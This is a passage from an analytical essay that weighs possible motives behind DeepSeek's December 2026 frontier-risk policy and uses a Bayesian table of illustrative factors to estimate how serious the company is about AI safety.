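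Conviction best explains why DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI. A company that wanted only a certificate could have chosen an assessor whose findings it could veto, or one of CAICT's tests, where a bad score usually stays anonymous. DeepSeek also limited the release of its strongest models, which have won it most of its fame and many of its users. The timing weakens this explanation, because a company with a settled concern about frontier risk would probably have published something with V4 in April.

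Wanting access to foreign markets would explain the vocabulary. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them a year later. But the policy wouldn't solve DeepSeek's best-known problem abroad. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked its app or banned it from government devices in early 2025, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, because they were worried about data and national security. The twelve-page policy covers bioweapons and loss of control but doesn't address where users' messages go.

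Expecting Chinese regulation would fit both the date and the structure of DeepSeek's policy. China's leaders had promised to create and improve AI laws after R1's success, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The three tiers also resemble the legal experts' proposal of May 2026, and a company that already runs its own tiers can offer them to officials as a substitute for harsher ones. DeepSeek's version suits the company better than the experts' version because its own committee decides and foreigners could still use an L3 model through the paid interface.

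A direct state request is the explanation with the least evidence. No ministry or association appears in the accounts of the release, DeepSeek published the text on its own site rather than at a forum, and press reports of the July meetings don't list the company among those that attended. Officials may still have given hints, and DeepSeek had reason to listen because Liang Wenfeng had met Xi.

The most likely explanation combines two of these. Expected Chinese and European rules probably determined when DeepSeek published its policy and what form it took, and employees who cared about the subject probably made it more demanding than it had to be. Liu Shengyu's essay and Chen Deli's warning show that some of its staff have strong views about where AI is going, although neither man wrote about the dangers the policy covers.

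### How far each event should move a reader

The table starts from the same 30% as before. Each factor is an invented figure for how many times more likely the event would be at a serious firm than at one that isn't serious.

| Date | Event | Factor | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Signs the pledge | 1.125 | 33% |
| September 2025 | Explains its training methods | 1 | 33% |
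| September 2025 | Reportedly evaluates frontier risks in private | 1.3 | 39% |
| November 2025 | Chen warns about jobs | 1.1 | 41% |
| April 2026 | Launches V4 without safety documentation | 0.7 | 33% |
| September 2026 | Liu's essay | 1 | 33% |
| November 2026 | Gao describes work on limiting abilities | 1.2 | 37% |
| November 2026 | Commissions the Concordia AI assessment | 4 | 70% |
| December 2026 | Publishes the risk policy | 1.5 | 78% |

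In the earlier example, publishing unflattering tests had a factor of six. The assessment gets four because it covers one model, came after that model's release and is useful for selling abroad. The policy gets only 1.5 because it followed the assessment within eight days and was probably part of the same project, so it isn't independent evidence. A reader might lower the assessment's factor to two if they think a company with no interest in frontier risk would also have hired Concordia AI, just to satisfy European customers. The final estimate would then be 63%.

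DeepSeek's next open-weight release will be a better test than anything on the list. The company promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, including a statement in which it would confirm that it completed the evaluation, list the risk areas covered, summarize the results and give its reasons for releasing the model. Suppose a serious firm would omit that statement 10% of the time and an unconcerned one 50% of the time. If the statement is missing on release day, the estimated probability that DeepSeek is serious should fall from 78% to about 41%. If it is there, the estimate should rise to about 86%.

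Outsiders can check the content too. If DeepSeek advertises that its new model beats every other open model at finding software flaws, the model belongs in L2 for cyberattacks, and the card should give results from tests without guardrails. Testers can download the weights, repeat the shutdown and jailbreak tests, and compare their results with the card. The most convincing evidence would be DeepSeek withholding or weakening a model that would have been well received, and explaining what it found. If it keeps the weights back and says only that the model is too powerful, its motive could just as easily be to sell access.
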